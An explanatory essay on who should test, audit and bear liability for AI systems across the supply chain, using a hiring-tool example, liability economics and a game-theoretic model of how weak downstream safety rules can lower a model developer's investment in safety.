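# Who should test, audit and manage the risks of AI: developers, deployers, regulators and the danger of regulatory capture

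## The AI supply chain and the meaning of testing, auditing and risk management

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that contribute to an AI product, from the makers of chips and training data to the organisation that uses the product. Some companies do almost all of this work in-house. Others use a programming interface (an API) to build on a model that another firm runs, or pay a supplier to build or adapt a system for them. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes all three arrangements for British policymakers.

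A model developer trains a model and supplies it to others or uses it itself. A system provider builds the model into a product, and a deployer uses that product in its own work. One company can hold several of these roles, and statutes such as the EU's AI Act have their own definitions of "provider" and "deployer". Regulators are public bodies with legal power to set, supervise or enforce rules for all of them.

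The chain became longer with general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. Developers of earlier, task-specific systems usually knew the final use, often worked on it with the customer, and could foresee most of the likely harms. Developers train a general-purpose model on a broad task, such as filling in missing words in text, and other companies then adapt it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can adapt a model without knowing how it was built, and without the developer knowing what the adaptation is for.

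### One hiring tool and three companies

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. Company B adapts the model with examples of CVs and job adverts, adds a parser (a component that turns a CV into structured data), and sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. Employer C, a hospital group, buys the tool and tells its recruiters to open only the files of applicants who score above 70.

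| | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, model developer | How it trained and tested the model; what B sends through the API | The model, for all its customers at once | B's access to the model |
| B, system provider | Its own adaptation data, settings and scores; little of A's training, and often not whom C hires | The parser, the scoring method, the timing of updates | Supply of the tool, or of one feature |
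| C, deployer | Its vacancies, its applicants, its cut-off and whom it hired; not how the scoring works | The cut-off, the features in use, the amount of human review | Its use of the tool, or any single rejection |

Real hiring tools are split between vendors and employers in much the same way. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research on AI hiring and the rules for it in the EU, New York City and Colorado. It finds that vendors control the design but can see little of the settings where employers use the tools, while employers choose and configure tools they cannot inspect.

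This matters for testing because faults can arise between components. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose B's parser reads 95% of men's CVs and 86% of women's and drops the rest, a ratio of 0.91. The scoring and C's cut-off then pass 40% of the remaining men and 34% of the remaining women, a ratio of 0.85. Each step's ratio is above the 80% threshold, but the whole process passes 38% of the men and 29% of the women, a ratio of 0.77, which is below it.

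Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and claim that no single party could audit the combined system even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong when the aim is only to detect a gap between groups. C can calculate the 0.77 without access to A's model. It needs only a record of who applied, who passed and which group each person belonged to (which employers do not always have). The claim is much more convincing when the aim is to diagnose and fix the gap. C cannot tell whether the gap began in the training data, the parser or the scoring. Even if it knew, it could move its cut-off but not retrain anything. B could retrain, but it does not control C's cut-off.

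### Precaution, explanation and payment

"Responsible" can mean having at least three different duties in this example: to take precautions before harm happens, to explain one's conduct (accountability), and to pay for harm afterwards (liability). *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) defines accountability as an arrangement in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. The law already splits the three duties between parties, though people often speak as if one party must carry them all.

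New York City's Local Law 144 puts the duty to explain on C, the employer, which must obtain a yearly bias audit of its hiring tool, publish a summary and notify candidates. B has no duties under the law and, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi, can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. Yet one of the most useful precautions is to repeat the tests whenever the scoring changes, and this depends on B, which decides when updates go out.

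B may be liable too. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, a vendor in B's position, and every one of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. US employment discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims of unequal impact to proceed on that basis, describing the software as "participating in the decisionmaking process". Chang defends this theory in *Algorithm as Agent*, arguing that the powers in C's column, including the ability to stop the tool, help to make B liable. An agent must act under its principal's control, and Chang argues that employers keep that control because they can end the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, check the outputs and override individual results.

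Workday disputes this, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" in filings of November 10, 2026, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that those features came from two different companies. It has asked the judge to refuse wider class actions and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people suing over age discrimination. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. Even if it rules against Workday, employers would remain liable for discriminatory hiring under the same statutes.

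A's position is the least clear. A component supplier is normally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier had a hand in the integration. Wang and colleagues note that this doctrine depends on courts being able to tell the component apart from the finished product. Once B has fine-tuned A's model, nobody can cleanly separate the two.

### An agent with credentials

This division is harder to maintain when the product takes actions. Suppose C buys an AI agent from B, again built on A's model. C gives it access to the recruitment mailbox, the applicant database and a company payment card, and tells it to fill a night-shift post by Friday. The agent places adverts, pays for them, writes to applicants and rejects some of them.

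*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. C chose the goal but not the steps, and the agent may bring in other agents or tools that C has never heard of. C's power to stop the system is also less useful with an agent. C could overturn a low score before anyone acted on it, but by the time C reads the agent's log, the agent has already spent the money and sent the rejections.

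Precautions therefore have to come earlier, and C has to take many of them because it decided what the agent could access. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts light controls for an agent that can only read. For an agent that can change a configuration and submit the result, it calls for preventive controls and evidence that a later reviewer can use, since fining the deployer afterwards does not undo the action.

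*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a public department that configures an agent, gives it credentials and presents it to citizens as acting for the department. A court would probably treat the agent as the department's instrument and hold the department responsible for what it did. However, Reed and colleagues note that liability depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took, so the law does not hold them responsible for every act of their agents or every failure of their machines. C lacks that foresight when its agent picks its own steps. If C's agent and a supplier's agent set each other off, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers, partly because present systems cannot reliably establish which agent is which and for whom it acts.

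### Testing, evaluation, audit and risk management

Testing means measuring what a model or product does on chosen inputs, and how it fails. Pre-deployment testing happens before anyone puts the system to use. Evaluation means using tests and other evidence to judge whether the system is good enough, or safe enough, for a stated purpose. Many researchers use "testing" and "evaluation" interchangeably. As an example of the difference, B might test its tool on 10,000 old applications and find that the scores agree with experienced recruiters 85% of the time. Evaluation would mean judging whether 85% is good enough for ranking nurses at C, given that the old applications came mostly from office workers.

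Wang and colleagues explain why B can turn test results into an evaluation more easily than A can. Task-specific tools like B's have an obvious target to measure, a bounded set of inputs, and results that another evaluator can reproduce. A can measure its model's general abilities, but the harm to an applicant depends on B's adaptation and C's cut-off, neither of which exists when A runs its tests.

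In an audit, someone with access to the evidence checks an organisation's claims or conduct against a stated standard. How independent that person must be is a separate question. Because an audit assesses the organisation, a model can pass its tests while its developer fails the audit. If a developer promised to test the exact version it releases, for example, it could publish excellent scores and still fail because the auditor finds that it tested an earlier version and kept no record of later changes. A developer could also follow its written procedure exactly and pass the audit while honestly reporting that its model failed half its tests.

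Everyday usage blurs this distinction. New York's "bias audit" consists mainly of selection rates for different groups, so it is closer to a test. The law also leaves unclear whether the parser, the scoring and the cut-off count separately or together. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 filed audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods, and another study that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports.

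Risk management is the continuing work of identifying, judging and reducing risks, and watching for new ones. Reed and colleagues find the same cycle in each regulatory system they examined: identify the risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then correct and improve. An audit describes a system at one point in time. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a screening tool that treats groups acceptably at 1,000 applications a month but not at 10,000 during a hiring surge, because a different mix of people has applied. The software has not changed, but an audit done before the surge would accurately describe only the earlier conditions.

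### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues call the limit on what each party can know the accountability horizon, "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". An organisation generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties they deal with, but may know nothing of the connections beyond.

In the hiring example, A knows B and may know that B sells to employers, but does not know about C's cut-off of 70. C knows B and may have read in a brochure that the tool runs on A's model, but does not know which firms labelled A's training data. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the horizon makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible", because it requires knowing both how a system was made and how people use it, and often nobody knows both.

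How far that conclusion applies depends on why the organisation using a system is unaware of a risk. Reed and colleagues list three possible reasons. Suppliers may withhold the information, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not know that it has created the risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several parts and appear only in use.

Contracts or law could remove much of the first obstacle. B could require C to report outcomes by group, and C could require notice of every update. Brown adds that deployers need a way to report problems back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them. But companies further down the chain have less bargaining power, because C depends on B, and B on A, far more than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues describe large providers that reserve the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming legal responsibility for its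 use. They suggest tracing data flows between companies, monitoring for misuse, and "know your customer" checks like those banks make, though they expect the last two to let a company see only a step or two further along the chain. That may be enough for a single hiring tool, but it clearly isn't for A, which has customers in every industry. Disclosure rules also can't reveal a fault that arises only when the parts work together.

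### What the 2026 mapping study measured

The problems a supplier misses matter more when many companies rely on it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues tried to measure that reliance from public documents. They started with 36 large model providers and searched the web for each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted the relationships described in more than 13,000 documents. Of the 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 matched the source on every field, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

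Google had the most established ties (1,345), followed by NVIDIA (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). NVIDIA had 1,817 organisations within two steps downstream of it. A separate ranking based on who supplies whom put chip and computing companies furthest upstream, with the chipmaker TSMC first, and US federal agencies and business customers such as Uber near the bottom.

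Cen and colleagues measured concentration using only established ties between companies. They used the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all companies have the same number of ties, to 1, when a single company has them all. They also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share of the ties. Its reciprocal is the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same index.

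| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of ties held by top 10% | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

So ties involving models are about as concentrated as if some 28 companies shared them equally, although 1,204 companies take part. These figures count reported relationships regardless of size, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. But their search method was bound to overstate concentration around the 36 starting companies, because every query named one of them. TSMC was not among the 36, so its place at the top of the supply ranking is harder to attribute to the method.

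The trend in concentration is less certain than its level. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share fell during 2023 and have since risen, which Cen and colleagues interpret as growing concentration. But the equal-sized equivalent they report also rose, which by their definition means less concentration.

The study is also better evidence of connection than of strict dependence. A tie between A and B does not show whether B could switch to a rival model in a week or would need a year. About 80% of the ties, counted month by month, are supported by only one document. Coverage is densest around the large model providers, so private contracts like the one between B and C are mostly missing.

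## Grounds for giving a safety duty to one party and not another

Writers on liability and regulation use five main grounds for giving a duty to one party rather than another: its control over the hazard, its knowledge of it, how cheaply it can prevent the harm, how much it benefits from the activity, and whether it can pay. The first three are mostly reasons to make a party take precautions, while the last two are mostly reasons to make it compensate people afterwards. These grounds often favour different companies, even within a single product, so they often don't support giving every safety duty to the few developers whose models so many other companies build on.

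### Control and knowledge

The argument from control is that the developer should have the duty to prevent harm. Such a duty does some good only if the party that has it can change whatever causes the harm, and in an AI product, only the developer can change the original model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output.

But the second premise assumes that the weights are the cause. In the hiring example, the employer's cut-off of 70 helped to produce the gap between men and women, and only the employer could change it. If the cut-off replaces the weights in the argument, the employer has the duty by the same reasoning. A defender of the control principle can accept this and say that one must identify the hazard before asking who controls it. That is a large concession, because the developer's control of the model then doesn't determine who has the safety duty for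 the product as a whole.

Duties are harder to assign when developers publish their weights for anyone to download. If duties depend only on control, a developer can avoid them by giving up control. One response is that the developer controlled the decision to publish and should be held responsible for it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) nonetheless puts liability first on the deployer that adapts an open model for a specific purpose, because the adaptation creates new risks.

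The argument from knowledge usually supports giving the duty to the deployer. Punishing a company for failing to prevent something it could not have foreseen is pointless and probably unfair. An employer that uses a hiring system knows its own vacancies and applicants, and the system's developer does not. However, a company can avoid learning about risks. A developer that runs few tests will foresee few harms, so a rule based on actual knowledge rewards it for testing less.

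The usual reply is to ask what the company should have known. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker chooses the shape of the die, though not which side lands up, and is responsible for the kinds of bad result that shape makes likely. On this view, it is enough that some customers will obviously use the model to rank people, and the developer need not foresee that a hospital group will rank nurses for night shifts. This works well for common uses. For rare ones, the result depends heavily on how broadly one draws the category, since almost any harm is foreseeable under a vague enough description.

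The developer controls the weights but cannot foresee every use, and the deployer, who knows the use, cannot inspect the model. A duty to share information would give each some of the knowledge it lacks. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommends that developers tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers tell developers about the changes they make and the effects they observe.

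### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible. A company that must pay for accidents will prevent the ones that cost less to prevent than to pay for. The law should therefore make the company with the lowest prevention costs pay, because it will prevent the most harm for the least money. Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes it as "the party or activity which can most cheaply avoid" the costs.

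Looking for the cheapest cost avoider differs from deciding negligence, where a court asks whether someone should have taken a particular precaution. Under the Hand formula, named after an American judge, failing to take a precaution is negligent when its burden is less than the probability of the accident times the loss. A court looking for the cheapest cost avoider does not need to make that comparison. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, quote a version of the test that Calabresi wrote with Jon Hirschoff, under which the court only has to decide who was best placed to make the comparison and act on it.

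A court would need a way to identify the cheapest cost avoider. The judge Richard Posner thought the concept a useful simplification, but in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005) he criticised Calabresi for condemning the existing fault system without studying how it operated. Much of the writing on AI is open to a similar criticism. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies in which developers tend to be the cheapest avoiders, but these studies analyse which rule would maximise welfare and don't measure what companies spend on finding faults.

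Calabresi and Melamed argued that if nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily correct a wrong assignment by inducing the right party to act. In an AI supply chain that is often the developer, which can write a testing requirement into its terms for every customer at once. A single employer can hardly make a developer retrain its model, though some large customers have more influence. Norhashim notes in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report of a discussion in Singapore, that banks negotiate specific terms with developers because the law holds banks directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems.

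### When both parties can take care

Looking for one cheapest avoider makes most sense when one party's care makes the other's unnecessary, but often both should take care. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such cases with an injurer and a victim, such as a driver and a pedestrian. The injurer spends x on care and the victim spends y. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either spends more, and an accident does harm h. The aim is to minimise the total cost of care and expected harm, x + y + p(x, y)h.

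According to Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, an injurer who always pays in full takes the right amount of care, given what the victim does. But the victim is fully compensated whatever happens and so has no incentive to spend anything on care. If the law holds only the developer or only the deployer liable, the other company is in much the same position, because harm to a job applicant, for example, costs it nothing (except perhaps its reputation).

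In a hypothetical example, an AI product may cause 1 million euros of harm, and taking care costs each company 20,000 euros.

| Who takes care | Probability of harm | Spending on care (euros) | Expected harm (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| One company | 6.5% | 20,000 | 65,000 | 85,000 |
| Both | 3.5% | 40,000 | 35,000 | 75,000 |

It is best if the developer and the deployer both take care. If the developer must pay for all harm, it will spend 20,000 euros to save 35,000. The deployer would save nothing by spending 20,000 euros, so it doesn't take care, and the total cost stays at 85,000 euros.

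Splitting the cost of harm equally between the two companies makes things worse. The first company to take care would spend 20,000 euros to cut expected harm by 35,000, but would itself save only 17,500. So neither company takes care, and the total cost is 100,000 euros.

Shavell analyses a rule that does better, under which the injurer pays unless the victim was careless. Applied to two companies, the rule makes the developer pay unless the deployer fell below a set standard of care, in which case the deployer pays. The deployer now takes care, because that costs 20,000 euros and carelessness would leave it with an expected bill of 65,000. The developer is still liable when the deployer has been careful, so it also spends 20,000 to cut its own expected bill from 65,000 to 35,000. The rule works only if a court can determine the right level of care for at least one of the companies, and it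 is far from clear that courts can do this for AI testing.

The right division may also change over time. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as a doctor, who relies on AI output that may be false. Making the professional liable gives them the right incentive to check the output, but gives the developer little reason to improve its accuracy. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the professional's incentive to check is distorted. In their model, the professional should be liable only when getting someone to check is critical, and liability should move to the developer once the technology is accurate enough to do without checking. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to be wary of any statute that permanently fixes the division of liability.

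### Benefit and ability to pay

The argument from benefit is partly that it is unfair for a company to make money by exposing other people to a risk and leave them with the losses. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) adds an economic reason. Under a negligence rule, careful taxi drivers pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so fares are too low and people take too many rides, which leads to too many accidents. If drivers must pay regardless of care, fares rise by the expected losses and people take fewer rides. By the same reasoning, a company that earns money from every additional use of a model should pay for the harm from those uses even if it tested the model carefully.

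The benefit principle does not single out one party, because everyone in the chain benefits. The developer collects fees, the system provider earns a margin, and the employer saves recruiters' time. Prices partly solve this problem, since a developer that pays for harm will charge the provider more, and the provider will then charge the employer more. But a company's profit does not show whether it could have prevented the harm, so the benefit principle can only help decide who pays. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can make both sides choose the right amount of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss.

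Ability to pay matters because liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets. If a start-up with 100,000 euros causes a loss of 5 million euros, it can lose only a fiftieth of that sum, so it has too little reason to prevent the loss. The law should therefore place the duty on a party with enough money to cover the loss.

Critics can fairly object that being rich does not put a company at fault. If liability simply followed wealth, a rich developer could end up paying for harm from a hiring tool it had never heard of, while the start-up that built the tool became even less careful. But lawmakers can take ability to pay into account without making the richest company liable for everything. Shavell lists vicarious liability as one remedy, which makes one party liable for another that cannot pay, and he limits it to parties with some control over the other. Lawmakers can also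 require a minimum level of assets, or regulate conduct directly, which works even on companies with little money.

A company also needs more than money to carry out a safety duty. Brown warns that a small business selling directly to customers may not have the power, access or capability to address every risk. Insurance would help such a business pay for harm but would not give it access to the model.

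### Two faults and 400 deployers

Another example, also with invented figures, shows why a single product can need more than one answer. A developer supplies a model to 400 deployers, which use it to score job applicants. The model gives low scores to CVs with a career break, whichever deployer uses it. The developer can find this fault once for 2 million euros. Each deployer could find it for 20,000 euros, or 8 million for all 400. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, but would not be if there were fewer than 100 deployers.

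*Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that one central change to a product's design can spare every user from having to be constantly careful.

The second fault appears only in local data. One hospital group records night shifts with a code that most employers use for disciplinary leave, so the tool gives low scores to its night nurses. The developer's 2-million-euro test misses the fault because it contains no such records, and spending more on the same test would not help. The hospital group can find the fault with a separate 20,000-euro check of its own applicants.

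To compare the possible rules, suppose each of the 400 deployers has some local fault of this kind. If nobody fixes them, the general fault causes expected harm of 12,000 euros per deployer (4.8 million in all), and the local faults cause 50,000 per deployer (20 million in all). Assume too that the right test always finds the fault and that fixing it is free.

| Who must test | Spending on tests (million euros) | Expected harm left (million euros) | Total (million euros) |
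|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Developer, for the whole product | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Deployers, for the whole product | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Developer for the general fault, deployers for local faults | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Making either side test the whole product costs millions more than dividing the testing by type of fault. The deployers' row also assumes that deployers would obey a direct order to test. If they were only liable for harm, none would spend 20,000 euros to avoid an expected loss of 12,000, and under the Hand formula none would be negligent. No one would find the general fault, even though a single test costing 2 million euros would have prevented 4.8 million euros of harm.

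The total cost would be lower still if one deployer found the general fault for 20,000 euros and told the other 399. But each deployer would prefer another to pay for the test, and the one that paid would gain nothing by sharing the result. The example also assumes that a deployer's local check would not reveal the general fault. If it did, the developer's test would be a waste of money.

These calculations support assigning duties by type of hazard, with the developer responsible for general faults and the deployer for local ones. Deliberate misuse is a separate case. The LessWrong post notes that a user can avoid misusing a product with almost no effort, whereas the designer faces an opponent who adapts to each new defence.

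Developers and deployers share responsibility for some hazards. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* discusses Microsoft's Bing chatbot and proposes making the developer liable for data problems unrelated to how people use the system. If the system takes in data from its users, the developer and deployer would be jointly liable for guarding against biased material users may feed it.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to classify the hazard. If an applicant complains, it may take a long investigation to find out whether a low score came from the model or from the hospital's shift codes, and until then nobody knows who had the duty.

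### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, no one person's part may be large or deliberate enough to justify blaming them for all of it. This is the problem of many hands. Brown applies the term to AI supply chains, where a small change by one company can have large effects elsewhere. In Hilbert's example, one company supplies training data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. A victim would struggle to prove how much each contributed.

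Critics of sharing the duty among all four argue that when everyone shares a duty, nobody performs it, as happened with the equal split in the first illustration. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, reach a similar conclusion for accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. If neither party knows the other's costs, neither can predict which of them a court will later call the least-cost avoider. Any care that one takes also lowers the other's expected costs, so each hopes to benefit from the other's spending, and together they spend too little. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this "the tragedy of common safety".

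Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer to fine a company for failing to take a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. The company then cannot avoid the fine by pointing to what someone else might have done. The objection to shared responsibility does not apply if each company has its own named task and its own penalty for skipping it. In the hiring example, the developer would test for general faults and the hospital group would check its own applicants. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa admit that they assume an ideal regulator and leave aside possible capture by private parties. That is a big omission, since the fine works only if the regulator has chosen the right precautions.

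Compensation needs its own arrangements, because people can be harmed even when every company does its task. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes a Colorado law, passed in 2026, that holds developers and deployers liable according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases. But relative fault is hard to prove. Hilbert would borrow from American environmental law, which makes each polluter liable for its share of the clean-up unless it can show otherwise. He also draws on the common fund that pays for vaccine injuries, where about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine was the cause. A similar fund for AI would get money to victims faster, but it would not encourage testing if every company paid in the same amount however carefully it worked.

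### Roles, upstream duties and use-only regulation

Business software vendors favour dividing duties by role. Their trade association, BSA, writes in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company." BSA describes much the same split in knowledge as in the hiring example, and says deployers are usually best placed to arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints.

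Much of BSA's position follows from the arguments about control and knowledge, and the 400-deployer example supports its view that no single company should have every duty. The position also benefits vendors, since it protects them from obligations for things "outside of their control". BSA tends to treat each company's present knowledge as fixed, but a legal duty could change it. For example, a developer that must monitor for misuse will learn more about how customers use its model.

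BSA's main precedent, the distinction in privacy laws between controllers and processors, is weaker than it looks. A controller decides how and why to process data, and a processor follows the controller's instructions. But a developer that supplies a model to a hospital made most of the important choices before the hospital became a customer, so it was not following the hospital's instructions when it trained the model.

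Others would put most duties on developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that developers should bear greater liability because operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers know more than operators do. *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (Segal, 2026) adds that courts tend to blame the human nearest the injury, such as a doctor, driver or loan officer, who often has no meaningful control over the system. Segal would hold the "best algorithmic risk governor" liable, judged by its control over training data, model architecture and monitoring, and its ability to see risks across all users.

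That deals well with the general fault in the model but poorly with the hospital's shift codes, which would barely show up in statistics covering 400 deployers. The title also exaggerates the break with Calabresi, because Segal builds on Calabresi's test of who is best placed to weigh the costs and act.

Others take the opposite extreme and would regulate only uses. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose comment NTIA quotes, wants regulators to concentrate on deployers because "operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society." The same model may be harmless in a spell-checker and dangerous in a hospital, so it makes some sense to wait and see how people use it. Supporters could add that liable deployers will insist on safer models, as the banks in Norhashim's account do.

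Shavell's analysis of restaurants suggests, though, that making most deployers liable would not help them choose safer models. If diners know the average risk of food poisoning but cannot tell which restaurants are safer, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to spend the money. Like the diners, a small employer choosing between models it cannot inspect could not tell which was safer, even if liability gave it a reason to want a safer one.

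## Effects of regulating only one end of the supply chain

Rules that cover only the companies adapting or using an AI model may also change what the model's developer does. As with liability, a developer that the rules don't cover may invest too little in safety, a risk that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak safety requirement on the downstream company alone can even leave the finished product less safe than no requirement would.

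Laufer and his co-authors work out in a theoretical model what two profit-maximising companies would do under stated assumptions. They use no data on real companies or laws, and in the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, they warn readers not to take the findings as "empirical observations about the current state of AI policy". The findings show that certain outcomes are possible, but they don't measure how often those outcomes happen.

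### The players, their moves and their payoffs

The game has a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model, and a domain specialist, a system provider that adapts the model for one field. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' clinical notes.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety (a floor) for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both. The developer then either decides how much to invest in safety or stays out. The specialist sees the result and either builds on it or stays out. If either stays out, there is no product and both earn nothing. Otherwise, they sell the product and split the revenue. Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's investment to a base camp from which the specialist can climb higher.

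In the full game, both companies invest in performance as well as safety. The simplest version has only safety. The developer brings safety to a level s₀, the specialist raises it to s₁, and the product earns r for each unit of final safety. The developer's share of revenue is δ, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. Their payoffs are:

- Developer: δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

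A company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further unit costs more than the one before. The specialist pays only for the safety it adds itself.

### Why a weak floor can lower safety

The developer's best choice depends on how the specialist will respond, so Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last move. If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and revenue is split equally, the specialist earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. It keeps adding safety until the marginal cost reaches 0.5, which happens at 0.25 units, however much safety the developer has already provided.

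The developer can predict this, so it expects final safety of s₀ + 0.25 and chooses s₀ to maximise 0.5(s₀ + 0.25) − s₀². The answer is again 0.25. The product ends up with safety of 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. (In general, the developer invests δr/2c₀ and the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁.)

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, below the 0.50 the companies would have reached anyway. The rule changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. Without the rule, the specialist would add only 0.25, and the developer would earn 0.125. With the rule, the specialist must add 0.40 to sell the product. Its profit would be 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is still better than staying out. The developer would earn 0.20, more than the 0.1875 it would earn by investing. So the developer invests nothing, and final safety falls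 from 0.50 to 0.40.

The table compares this with other rules. Laufer and colleagues worked out the first and last rows, and the others follow from the same equations with the revenue split held equal.

| Rule | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
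| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.30 would change nothing, because the developer would earn only 0.15 by relying on it. In this example, the rule backfires only if the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50. The loss is greatest just above 0.375, where the product loses about a quarter of its safety. Laufer calls a rule "weak" if it is set at or below the level the companies would have reached anyway. Regulators can't easily know that level, and a legislature that set the floor slightly below current practice could make the product less safe.

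The strong downstream rule, by contrast, makes the developer invest more than it would with no rule. If the developer invested nothing, the specialist would have to spend 1.00 to earn 0.50 and would stay out of the market, so the developer invests just enough to keep it in. The game is therefore not an argument against regulating downstream companies in general. In this game, any floor above 0.50 and up to 2.00 raises safety, while a higher floor makes the companies abandon the product. On safety alone, the strong downstream rule does as well as the rule on both companies, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, so a small rise in the specialist's costs would drive it out.

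The effect does not depend on these numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the safety-only game, for every revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor backfires. When the game includes performance, they prove that some weak floor backfires whenever costs are squared and both companies would invest in safety and performance if there were no rule.

Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate the revenue split after hearing the rule. Across 49,686 simulated games, some rules backfired under each of the three bargaining methods. But renegotiation can shrink the problem. If the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit, the 0.40 floor in the example no longer backfires, because the developer would get just under 40% of revenue and, with that share, would rather keep investing. The 0.49 floor that Laufer and colleagues analysed still backfires,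 but it lowers final safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

### Regulation as a commitment device

The last row of the table shows the other main result. With floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without rules. This seems odd, since a rule only removes options the companies already had.

As with the equal split of liability, each company pays for all of its own safety work but gets only half of the benefit, so it invests too little. Their joint profit would be highest if each contributed 0.50, but an agreement to do so would not hold. Once the developer has invested 0.50, the specialist earns 0.3125 by adding 0.25 and only 0.25 by contributing the agreed 0.50. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. The developer expects this, so it doesn't invest the extra amount.

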